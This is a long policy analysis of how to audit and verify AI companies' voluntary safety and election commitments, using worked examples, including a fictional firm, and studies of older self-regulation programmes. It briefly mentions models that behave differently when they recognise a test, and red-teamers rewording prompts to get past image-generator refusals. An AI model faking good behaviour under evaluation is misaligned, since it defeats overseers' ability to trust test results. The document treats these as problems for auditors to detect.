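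At either level, the auditor needs suitable criteria, meaning a standard clear enough that two competent auditors would reach similar conclusions. An auditor can check the claim "The company closed 412 accounts for faking candidates" once Tern defines a fake, but can't check "The company's controls work as intended" until the company writes down what it intended. An auditor working under the White House accord will therefore have trouble starting before the company has its minimum standards in place, and those aren't due until a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor.

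Under ISAE 3000, if a company withholds important evidence, the auditor has to say so by qualifying the conclusion or declining to give one. If Apollo's pilot were an ISAE 3000 engagement, Apollo would have to report its complaint about access in this way.

Financial auditors keep most of their evidence private too. Investors still give weight to their opinions because auditors follow a published standard, regulators can inspect their files, and in many countries investors can sue them. METR's readers have none of these protections, so redactions in its report matter more than they would in a bank's audit.

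### Assurance levels for frontier AI

Even a reasonable assurance engagement relies to some extent on honest records, and a company that wanted to hide a dangerous model could leave it out of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale to address this problem. Its AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1 to AAL-4, and at each step the auditor takes less on trust from the company.

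An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems over a limited period, with limited access, and is roughly the best of what AI companies already allow. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier developers in general. For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2, which requires deeper access to the company's information, as a near-term goal. AAL-4 is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, so it would be strong enough to support agreements between countries. The two highest levels depend partly on techniques that don't exist yet.

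On this scale, Transluce's six weeks with a handful of models look like AAL-1. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered only one question, but it seems closer to AAL-2 because METR had interviews and company-wide data. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and METR neither asked for nor got a chance to use the unreleased models. Neither arrangement would reliably catch a company determined to lie.

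A good audit report would use both scales because they measure different things. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that a company's published safety tests match its records, yet lack the access needed to discover a second, secret set of tests.

### When a company reports only that it has hired an auditor

Suppose one of the six signatories posts a single sentence on 30 December 2026: "We have engaged a leading independent auditor to review our frontier AI controls." If the auditor confirms the contract, the company has met the deadline. But readers have gained no assurance of either kind, because the auditor hasn't reached a conclusion and the engagement doesn't yet have a level on the scale from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

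Whether an accountant gives a conclusion depends on what the company bought. In "agreed-upon procedures", the client specifies the checks and the accountant only reports the results. One company might hire a firm to give reasonable assurance on all its monitoring in 2027, while another might pay for a two-week check of the access records for one model. Both could describe the work in the same words in their progress reports.

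An assessor should ask the company for the engagement letter, the document in which an auditor and client agree the terms. The checklist already has a place for the auditor's scope and access. If the company won't publish the letter, four more answers would cover most of the rest:

- What written standard will the auditor measure the controls against?
- Will it give reasonable assurance, limited assurance or none?
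- Who decides when it asks for more access?
- Will the public get the conclusion, including any qualification, and learn about it if the auditor resigns?

OpenAI's four agreements raise a small problem of wording, because Transluce isn't taking payment and it is debatable whether OpenAI has "hired" it, the word used in reports of the December deadline. The September wording is looser, so the lenient reading is fairer and OpenAI should pass. The column for substance should record that Transluce is examining some alignment tests for six weeks, a small part of the controls the accord describes.

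### Is inside access worth the trouble?

The direct cost of checking claims from inside a company is lower than companies might suggest. METR's team spent about 27 person-weeks at Anthropic, or roughly half a person-year. Doing the same at all six signatories would take about three person-years, plus the time of interviewed employees. These companies spend billions of dollars on AI, so the expense is a weak reason to refuse.

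Finding qualified assessors is harder. They have to understand how frontier models are trained, how the models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to audit an organisation. Few people can do all of this, and many of them work for AI companies or used to. METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says assessors need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Her point holds even though Hugging Face is itself in early talks to evaluate Anthropic. A large accounting firm could supply more staff and stricter independence rules, but it may have nobody who would notice that a model was faking good behaviour.

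Each assessor with inside access is another person who could leak secrets or have an account stolen. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the work on site and on company devices, as OpenAI does. A company that already gives hundreds or thousands of employees access to the same systems can't plausibly argue that adding six people screened in advance makes those systems unsafe.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence is partly commercial, but the company also makes the safety argument that details of how to speed up AI research could help less careful developers do the same. But a company can make that argument for almost any redaction, and outsiders can't test it. METR didn't endorse the reasoning. In an earlier case, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had kept out of its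 public report, but METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to withhold them.

Someone outside the company should make that check. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and supports a subpoena. A less confrontational option would be to have a second assessor, bound by the same secrecy, read the redacted passages and publish a judgement on whether the passages contain secrets and whether they support the conclusion. This would take one qualified person a few days.

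## Finding out whether signing changed anything

A company can report truthfully on work it would have done without signing anything. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking a year after the first White House commitments, but it was unclear whether they would have done so anyway.

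To judge whether signing the AI Elections Accord changed what companies did in 2024, an assessor can check whether the work began before the signing, whether companies that didn't sign changed just as much, and whether the work continued after the report came out. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe what the signatories would have done without the accord.

### Putting the claims in date order

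Several of the companies' entries on the AI Elections Accord site describe work that is older than the accord.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 | TikTok gave creators a tool for labelling AI-made content and began requiring labels on realistic scenes |
| By January 2024 | Google began requiring election advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made content |
| January 2024 | Meta began requiring similar disclosures in ads about politics and social issues |
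| 16 February 2024 | The companies announced the accord |
| April 2024 | GitHub proposed its rule on deepfake tools |
| May 2024 | TikTok began reading C2PA records; Meta began labelling images from other companies' generators |
| August 2024 | McAfee launched its Deepfake Detector |
| September 2024 | Meta joined C2PA's steering committee |

Google's entry gives no date for its advertising rule, but Google wrote that it was the first technology company to have one. The rule must therefore be older than Meta's, which Meta announced in November 2023, three months before the signing. TikTok's count of 37 million creators seems to start in 2023, so it probably includes people who used the labelling tool before TikTok signed.

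The baseline is what a company was already doing before it signed, so it includes any work that predates the accord. The accord may still have affected that work, since a company that knows it is about to sign may act early, and one that has signed may find it harder to drop an existing rule. But the company should have to show this, because the simpler explanation is that it had already decided to do the work.

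A launch date after the signing doesn't prove that the accord caused the work, either. Meta started labelling other companies' images in May, but it had announced the plan on 6 February, ten days before the signing. McAfee had shown an early version of its audio detector at a trade show in January. An assessor should look for when the company decided to act. Outsiders usually have to rely on the first public announcement, but an assessor inside the company can ask for the project's approval document.

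Other pressures can arrive at the same time as an accord. TikTok began using C2PA records three months after it signed. But the European Commission had issued election guidelines for large platforms in March that covered the labelling of deepfakes, and EU countries were due to vote in June. TikTok might well have done the same without the accord.

GitHub has a better case than most that signing the accord changed something. It proposed its rule two months after the signing and tied the change to the accord in its progress entry. But the rule also covers non-consensual sexual images, which the accord doesn't mention, so GitHub had at least one other reason to write it.

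The date test also applies to the White House accord of September 2026. OpenAI counts its embedded assessors towards that accord, but 17 days before the signing, Sam Altman had already pledged to match Anthropic by bringing them in. Unless the companies were already discussing the accord by then, competition with Anthropic is the better explanation. The accord may still have affected how quickly OpenAI acted.

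### Comparing signatories with other companies

If signing made a difference, signatories should have changed more than similar companies that didn't sign. A single test after the signing can't show this. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (March 2024) tried 40 prompts on each of four image generators, rewording the prompts to get around any refusals. Three of the generators belonged to signatories. The table gives the share of prompts that produced a realistic and misleading image.

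| Generator | Did its company sign? | Prompts about candidates | Prompts about voting | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | No | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | Yes | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | Yes | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI) | Yes | 0% | 55% | 28% |

The signatories' tools failed on a third of the prompts, and Midjourney failed on almost two thirds. The accord probably didn't cause most of this gap, because the Center published its results within weeks of the signing, which left the companies little time to build new safeguards.

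Nearly all of the gap also comes from pictures of candidates, which Microsoft and OpenAI blocked completely. On voting prompts, Microsoft's tool did worse than Midjourney. The three signatories together failed on 57 percent of these prompts and Midjourney failed on 65 percent, but a test with 20 voting prompts per tool is too small to show a real difference between them. DreamStudio's low score has little to do with its safeguards. It rarely refused a request, but many of its pictures had errors that made them unconvincing.

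A test like this is more useful as the first half of a comparison. If someone had repeated it on the same four tools a year later, they could have used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed.

Suppose Tern Audio and five other voice-cloning firms sign an accord, and six competitors don't. Testers try to copy candidates' voices with all twelve tools just before the signing and again a year later, and record the share of attempts that succeed.

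| | Before signing | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six signatories | 60% | 35% | −25 points |
| Six other firms | 80% | 65% | −15 points |

The signatories might claim credit for the whole 25-point fall. A critic who looked only at the second test might say that signatories are 30 points safer than the rest. Both figures are too high as estimates of what the accord did. The other firms improved by 15 points without signing, perhaps because of a new law or better software that everyone could buy. The signatories had also started 20 points ahead. Difference-in-differences removes both of these advantages:

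(35 − 60) − (65 − 80) = −25 + 15 = −10 percentage points

The estimated effect of the accord is therefore a 10-point fall. This estimate is right only if the signatories would, without signing, have improved by the same 15 points as everyone else.

Nobody can observe that directly, but earlier data can make it more or less believable. Suppose the testers also have results from a year before the signing, when they succeeded 70 percent of the time with the future signatories' tools and 80 percent with the others. The gap between the groups then grew from 10 points to 20 by the signing and to 30 a year later. Since it widened just as quickly before the accord as afterwards, the data give no reason to think the accord did anything.

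This happens easily because companies choose whether to sign. A firm already building safeguards can promise them with little extra work, so it has more reason to sign than a firm with no such plans. Wang and colleagues suspected something similar about the 2023 commitments, which seemed to suit the early, higher-scoring signatories better than the later ones.

Comparing signatories with other firms can also make an accord look less effective than it was. If signatories share their detection methods with the whole industry, the other firms improve too, and the gap between the two groups shrinks even though the accord is working. Asking the other firms where they got their methods would help show whether this happened.

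The main difficulty with the Elections Accord is that almost every large American platform signed it, which leaves few companies to compare them with, though some of those are useful cases. Senator Mark Warner sent the same list of measures to 17 companies (*Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026). Nine of them had signed the accord, counting TikTok's American business. The other eight included Midjourney, Pinterest and Reddit. His 2024 letter had gone only to signatories, but an assessor can use the newer one to put the same questions to both groups.

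For the 2026 White House accord, Microsoft and Amazon are probably the best comparison, because both develop advanced models and neither signed it. An assessor could record now whether each has an outside auditor and a board committee for AI safety, then check again in a year. If both companies adopt these measures at about the same pace as the six signatories, the accord probably made little difference.

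### Evidence from older voluntary programmes

Researchers have made such comparisons in industries with better data. American chemical companies started Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters, and reported their own progress. The association did not normally penalise members that fell short.

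In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox could test the results because American law requires factories to report their toxic releases, whether or not the owner belongs to any programme. They followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each with plants of a similar size in the same line of business. Members' plants polluted more than comparable plants and improved more slowly than non-members' plants after the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without penalties is vulnerable to companies that join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

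The chemical companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than those that didn't, while the companies that signed the Elections Accord had more cautious image generators than those that didn't. Simply comparing members with non-members could therefore have made Responsible Care look less effective than it was and the accord look more effective than it was.

Later research linked membership in Responsible Care to more pollution but fewer accidents. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than statistically similar plants whose owners hadn't joined. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that membership reduced accidents by more than two thirds, or about three a year for every 100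 plants. The results may differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

AI companies may be more likely to keep commitments that serve their own interests. Securing model weights protects a company's most valuable asset, while labelling a fake video mostly benefits other people. An accord that covers both could succeed on one and fail on the other. A single verdict on the whole accord would hide that difference, which is the most useful finding.

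Researchers have also disagreed about whether a voluntary programme or an earlier trend caused an improvement. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to halve their releases of 17 chemicals by 1995. It measured the cuts from 1988, so companies could count three years of reductions made before the programme began. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found that taking part reduced releases. *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) attributed the fall largely to a trend already under way.

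Results are better for programmes with outside checks. To be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, a factory has to pass an audit by an outside firm. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that certified American factories cut their pollution more than comparable uncertified ones. The standard doesn't set pollution limits, so the audits cover only how a factory manages its pollution. The 2026 accord also calls for outside audits of a company's own controls, so this finding is encouraging, but only if the auditors finish their work and a bad result has consequences.

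The UN Global Compact is closer to the AI accords in how companies report. Since 2000, thousands of companies have joined it and promised to respect principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Each must publish a yearly progress report, and the UN has removed thousands of companies for not doing so. This rule is far stricter than the Elections Accord, whose signatories could publish nothing and remain on the list. But the UN mainly checks that a report exists and covers the required subjects, and doesn't audit whether it is true.

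*Implementing Corporate Social Responsibility* (Schembera, 2018) found that companies implemented more of the UN Global Compact's principles the longer they had been members. This suggests that regular reporting can encourage steady work, but the evidence came from the companies' own reports, so the improvement may partly reflect better report writing. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2015) used outside ratings of almost 3,000 American companies. Members did worse than non-members on the costly parts of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on the more superficial parts. The equivalent under an AI accord would be companies that publish more policies and join more committees without making their products safer.

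### Checking again after the report

A company can also drop a safeguard after receiving credit for it. To catch this, an assessor should save a dated copy of every page the company cites and compare it with the current page after six months and again after a year. The Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, can often supply versions the assessor didn't save.

The Elections Accord has lapsed. As its term ended in February 2025, Just Security urged the companies to replace it with something more lasting, but they don't seem to have done so. The latest event the Munich Security Conference lists for the accord is a roundtable that month. The progress page stops at September 2024, and the Brennan Center counted no requests for information after its own in December 2024. The groups behind the Verified Voting letter were still asking for a renewal in June 2026.

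Some companies have since announced their own plans. OpenAI published one for the 2026 midterms, which CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* describes as building on the 2024 commitments. The plan included a new agreement with the Associated Press to share election data, but OpenAI had already announced other parts separately. Such a plan is welcome, though OpenAI can change it without breaking a promise to anyone else.

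A signatory that dropped a safeguard in 2025 or 2026 therefore didn't break the accord, but the change still matters to anyone who relies on the company's old report. Meta's entry of September 2024 described a "robust network" of outside fact-checkers, whose ratings led Meta to show false posts to fewer people. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace the programme in the United States with notes written by users. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, justified the change in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025) by saying that fact-checkers' biases had affected what they chose to check, and that Meta had been removing too much legitimate speech.

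The groups in the Verified Voting letter objected to the replacement. They cited research that users' notes had failed to keep up with election falsehoods on some platforms in 2024, and asked for professional fact-checking to return. Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026) announced a letter from 18 lawmakers to Mark Zuckerberg. *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta's Content Moderation 'Inadequate' Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Jackson, 2026) reported that Mullin, interviewed about the letter, was also worried about Meta automating its risk reviews. By October, senior Democrats were warning technology companies about "backsliding" on election security, according to *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). None of this makes Meta's 2024 entry false, so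 an assessor should keep the original rating and add "ended in the US, January 2025" beside it.

OpenAI narrowed its safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework. The first version listed four categories to track: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only three categories and leaves out persuasion. It is dated 15 April 2025, nine weeks after the deadline for safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments.

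OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The company said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including investigating misuse and prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning. One critic told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable because a model's ability to manipulate people is hard to measure before release.

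The researcher has a point about measurement, but usage rules work mainly once people have the model, so they don't replace a test before release. OpenAI had not promised in Munich or Seoul to test specifically for persuasion. The fair entry is "narrowed, with a public explanation", and the framework is no longer evidence that OpenAI tests for this risk.

When a company deletes a commitment from its website, that doesn't always mean it has withdrawn the commitment. In March 2025 The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed several of its 2023 White House commitments from its transparency hub, a set of pages about its safety work. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that they included pledges to share information on managing risks and to research bias. A commitment on AI-made sexual images stayed up. Jack Clark, an Anthropic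 co-founder, replied that the removal was not a change in substance and that the company was working on a fix. People of Color in Tech (2025) quotes him as writing, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments."

Anthropic (2025) introduced the August version of its hub as an account of how it was meeting its voluntary commitments, and it kept that introduction in July 2026. It organized both versions by subject rather than by accord because the accords overlap. This is convenient for the company and for many readers, but it makes a missing promise harder to spot, so an assessor should check the hub against the original list of eight commitments.

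The change of president did not end those commitments. In the 2023 text, the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies had made their promises separately from that order. Clark's reply covers only one of the 16 companies. An assessor should ask the other 15 for a statement dated after the change of president, and record any that don't reply as "unknown" rather than "withdrawn".

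Unlike the previous episode, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy changed what it had promised. The company dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*. Counting deleted web pages alone would not reveal this difference.

Safeguards in a product can disappear while the written policy stays the same, so the assessor should also repeat product tests. In October 2026 the Brennan Center reran the prompts it had tried on six image generators that spring. The Center's *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported real safety improvements at only one company. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) identified two tools that had worsened. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark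 on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April.

Google also uses an invisible watermark called SynthID, so losing the visible one doesn't mean that Google stopped marking its images. But ordinary voters can't see SynthID, and Warner had asked Google and others that March for prominent visible watermarks. A single changed answer from Meta AI is weak evidence that a safeguard changed.

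OpenAI was the company that improved. In the spring, ChatGPT's fast mode had removed a "fictional" watermark from a fake government memo on request, while its slower mode refused. By October, the fast mode would draw only a cartoon of the memo, and the slower mode refused to make it at all. OpenAI made these changes well over a year after the Elections Accord expired, so the accord did not require them. The approaching midterms, new state laws and the Center's earlier tests are possible reasons.

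## Writing a report that others can check

An assessor often has to search archived pages to find out when a safeguard began, what it replaced and whether it still exists. The company already knows the answers and could include them in its report. The people who draft the next accord could make sure it does by agreeing in advance what every entry has to contain.

A checkable entry has nine fields: the commitment, the action, the date, the baseline, a count with its denominator, an error rate, a link to the evidence, the name of whoever verified the claim, and what the company hasn't done. The table shows these fields for Tern Audio's closed accounts, with fictional figures, and for GitHub's paragraph on the AI Elections Accord site. GitHub's column also uses the public record of its rule.

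| Field | Tern Audio | GitHub, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | "Stop customers from using the tool to fake the voices of election candidates" | Missing. GitHub named the accord but none of its eight commitments |
| Action | Closed accounts that had faked a candidate's voice | Banned projects designed for making disinformation or non-consensual sexual images with synthetic media, or that encourage it; "actioned" some projects |
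| Date | 1 March to 5 November | Proposed the rule on 18 April and applied it after 20 May; no dates for enforcement |
| Baseline | 38 closures in the same months a year earlier | Missing |
| Count and denominator | 412 accounts closed, out of 1,900 that users or software had flagged | Missing |
| Error rate | 3 mistakes in a random sample of 60 closures; 6 missed fakes in a random sample of 2,000 October recordings | Missing |
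| Evidence | Tern's definition of a fake; monthly figures | The text of the rule and the public discussion of it; nothing on enforcement |
| Verified by | A university team, which chose both samples; nobody checked the baseline | Nobody named. A campaign group listed some removals, but none over disinformation |
| Not done | No checks on recordings in Spanish | Missing. GitHub confirmed elsewhere that general-purpose tools are exempt |

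GitHub left out five of the nine fields, though it could probably have filled most of them from its own records. It should count disinformation tools separately from tools for sexual images, because the accord covers only deception about elections. It should also state how many projects people reported. Removing 40 of 50 reported projects would mean that GitHub enforced the rule strictly, while removing 40 of 5,000 would mean that it either rejected nearly every report or never got to most of them.

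GitHub can wrongly remove a project or wrongly leave one up, so it needs an error rate for each. It could give the share of removals that it reversed on appeal, and estimate the other rate by having a second reviewer check a random sample of the projects it left up.

A company that has never measured something should write "not measured" rather than leave out the field. Readers then know that the figure doesn't exist, and they can ask for it next year.

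### The OECD's questionnaire

The nearest thing AI companies have to a standard form is a voluntary reporting framework run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It covers the code of conduct that the G7 governments adopted in 2023 as part of their Hiroshima AI Process. The framework's first version, launched in February 2025, had 39 questions, most of them open-ended.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) analysed the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations wrote about the whole company, ten mixed company-wide policies with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about models, so readers had trouble comparing the reports. Most reports didn't clearly separate measures already in use from those being planned or piloted. They described safety tests but rarely gave figures such as error rates. Some of the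 developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, and pointed to their own published documents instead.

Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which invited companies to say they did something without explaining what it involved. The OECD has since simplified the questions. Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, also includes separate guidance for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI (OECD, 2026).

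The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions, most with boxes to tick. The tick boxes make companies much easier to compare. In the first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, a question about detecting insider threats shared one text box with four other questions on security. Companies now tick boxes to show whether they vet staff, monitor for unauthorised access, train employees and have a procedure for handling suspicious cases.

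A tick still proves little, because a company can tick "independent third-party red teaming" whether it paid one outside tester for a week or fifty for a year. Many questions have a "metrics used" space for the names of the metrics but not the results. The form has no field for a baseline, an error rate or the name of anyone who checked the answers. Four months before the launch, Bogen and colleagues had recommended that companies show which parts of a report an outsider had audited, when, and with what findings. Only the question about AI agents (systems that act on their own) has a box for "Not currently implemented".

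The OECD lists 35 reports from the first 11 months of 2026, up from 25 in 2025. They come from companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, but also from the operator of the Paris metro and a Korean preparatory school, so readers can learn little about frontier AI from the total. Of the six companies that signed the 2026 White House accord, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported, but Meta, Nvidia and xAI have not.

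Keeping companies in the scheme has been harder. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without reporting again. At the May launch, 57 organisations had pledged to use the new version, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had done so, and Amazon and Mistral were among those that hadn't.

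The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to report at least every twelve months and to state that the contents are true to the best of their knowledge. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for reporting late or giving inaccurate information. But its staff check only that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, so someone else would have to discover a false answer.

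### Reports on child safety

Companies have admitted to more gaps under Safety by Design, a set of commitments to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material and other sexual harms to children. The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human launched it in April 2024. Thorn (2025) lists eleven participating companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI.

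The organisers recommended quarterly reports for everyone, but some companies agreed only to annual ones, as Portnoff explained in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. Three small companies, Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, reported quarterly until January 2025. Thorn then moved everyone to annual reporting. All eleven companies took part in the first annual report, which covers April 2024 to April 2025 and came out in October 2025. As of August 2026, Thorn's page listed no later round of reporting.

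*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's annual report, has a "Not Yet Implemented" heading that every accord could copy. Under it, Thorn lists the gaps between what a company promised and what it says it has done. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, had not yet made consistent red-teaming part of its work and had held only two practice runs. In the October 2024 quarterly reports, Metaphysic and Civitai, a site that hosts other people's image models, both reported no progress since July. Civitai cited other priorities, and Metaphysic was busy raising money.

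However, companies could decline this analysis. In the opening chapter, on how companies build their models, Thorn analysed the gaps of Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral, but not those of Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. A reader who only counted gaps would therefore penalise the companies that had agreed to have theirs listed. Companies could also skip Thorn's survey and link to a report they had already published. Five provided links, and some of them also answered the survey.

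The numbers have the same weakness as those in the Elections Accord. By October 2024, six months after it joined, Civitai had detected over 120,000 prompts that broke its rules. The total passed 252,000 by January, so detections rose from about 20,000 a month to about 44,000. Without the total number of prompts, nobody can tell whether abuse became more common, the site got busier or Civitai got better at catching it.

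Thorn's summary, *Safety by Design* (2025), cites hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and hundreds of removed models as evidence that the approach is effective. The companies reported these figures themselves, and Thorn didn't verify any of the data. The figures suggest that companies stopped a lot of attempts, but they don't measure how many got through.

| | OECD, version 2.0 | Safety by Design |
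|---|---|---|
| Latest round | 35 reports in 2026, up to the end of November | 11 companies, April 2024 to April 2025 |
| What a participant must provide | Answers to the starred questions | A public report of its own or answers to Thorn's survey |
| What it may leave out | Its size, its compliance costs and further documents | The analysis of gaps and, in practice, many of the figures |
| Starting point for counts | None | The date the company joined |
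| Outside check of the substance | None | None |

### Proposals for the next accord

The Brennan Center blamed the design of the Elections Accord for making companies' reports hard to verify. The signatories had given civil society groups no part in the accord and no means of auditing it. The Center recommended that future accords include detailed reporting standards and ways for the public to check compliance. Under its proposal, signatories would pay into a common fund for independent audits, and a board of experts from universities and civil society would supervise the auditors. Non-profits would also help write the accord and evaluate the companies regularly.

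Wang and colleagues drew three recommendations from their study of the 2023 White House commitments.

- Commitments should be precise. Each should state its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it.
- Commitments should be targeted at particular companies, or at one layer of the industry, such as those that train models. Several companies had promised to protect model weights although they largely don't develop models.
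- The public should be able to verify them. For example, companies could report six months after signing on what they had done about each commitment, and whether they would have done it anyway.

The auditor promise in the 2026 White House accord has no date for any result. A version that followed both sets of advice might read: "By 31 December 2026, each signatory that trains frontier models will sign a contract with an auditor from the independent board's list. By 30 September 2027, the auditor will publish its conclusion on the controls in Annex A and list any evidence the company withheld." The first progress reports would be due on 29 March 2027, six months after the signing.

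Companies could threaten to stop paying into the common fund after a bad result, so they should pay for several years in advance. Each company's share should also depend on its revenue. If the 27 signatories of the Elections Accord had paid equally, Nota, a much smaller company, would have owed as much as Google.

### Four objections

Companies worried that detailed reports would help attackers can disclose which kinds of protection they have without describing how those protections work. On the OECD's form, for example, a company can tick that it keeps weights in an access-controlled environment and logs who opens them, and a thief would learn almost nothing from that. An auditor can review the details in private, and the "verified by" field shows readers that someone has done so.

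New York's frontier AI law divides information in a similar way. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains that developers must publish a safety framework but send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

Time and money are weaker objections, at least for large companies. The OECD estimates that its form takes three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information. That seems optimistic for a company with thousands of employees. Measuring error rates takes longer, but if each of Tern's 2,000 sampled recordings lasts 30 seconds, one person could listen to them all in about 17 hours. Even at $500,000 per person-year, an inside audit on the scale of METR's work at Anthropic would cost each White House signatory only about $250,000.

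Small companies have a better case. Bogen and colleagues found that they may lack the staff and policy knowledge for the OECD's process, and that firms that build on other companies' models often can't answer questions about training data. An accord can set lighter requirements for them, as Wang and colleagues' advice on targeting implies. The OECD's new form also has an optional question about how much staff time and money companies spend on compliance, and their answers may provide better evidence of the burden.

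The most serious of the four objections is that companies may refuse to sign. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, citing legal uncertainty, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Companies that had reported to the OECD objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested ranking or scoring their reports. Thorn kept eleven companies involved partly by letting them choose how often to report and in what form.

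Still, a long list of signatories does little good if many of them report nothing useful. An accord could require every signatory to fill in the commitment, action, date and "not done" fields, which take almost no effort, and phase in counts and error rates over two years. Governments and large customers could also reward good reports by considering their quality when deciding what to buy or fund, as Bogen and colleagues suggest. A company's refusal to fill in even the basic fields is useful information for those customers.

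Companies can also game metrics. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. If readers judge Tern by the number of accounts it closes, it can raise that number by closing hundreds of dormant ones.

Some figures are misleading even when nobody is manipulating them. Mistral told Thorn that it had audited 100 percent of its datasets for child sexual abuse material. Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that the figure refers to Mistral's general filter for sexual content, which may miss material with the particular features of child abuse. Civitai reported that 100 percent of the images and videos made on its site carry metadata about their origin, but the report also notes that people who misuse such images can remove the metadata.

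Counts are harder to game when each is paired with an error rate. Tern gains nothing from closing dormant accounts if an auditor also measures how many fakes it missed. The company should also keep its definitions the same each year, or recalculate the old figures when the definitions change. No set of metrics will cover everything, so the "not done" field should stay open for problems that nobody thought to count.

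### When a false report breaks the law

Breaking a voluntary promise usually carries no legal penalty, but lying about having kept it can. If one of the White House signatories misses the deadline for hiring an auditor and admits it, nobody can fine it under the accord. But falsely announcing that it has hired one may break other laws.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the business meant to deceive anyone. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was only 53 percent accurate when tested on general-purpose text. A company that exaggerated the accuracy of its deepfake detector in a progress report could face a similar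 case. The FTC would find it harder to show that a false claim about a board committee affected what consumers bought.

The law firm Benesch points out that state attorneys general can use their own consumer protection laws in the same way, without waiting for new AI legislation. In 2024, for example, the Texas attorney general investigated an AI healthcare company over misleading claims.

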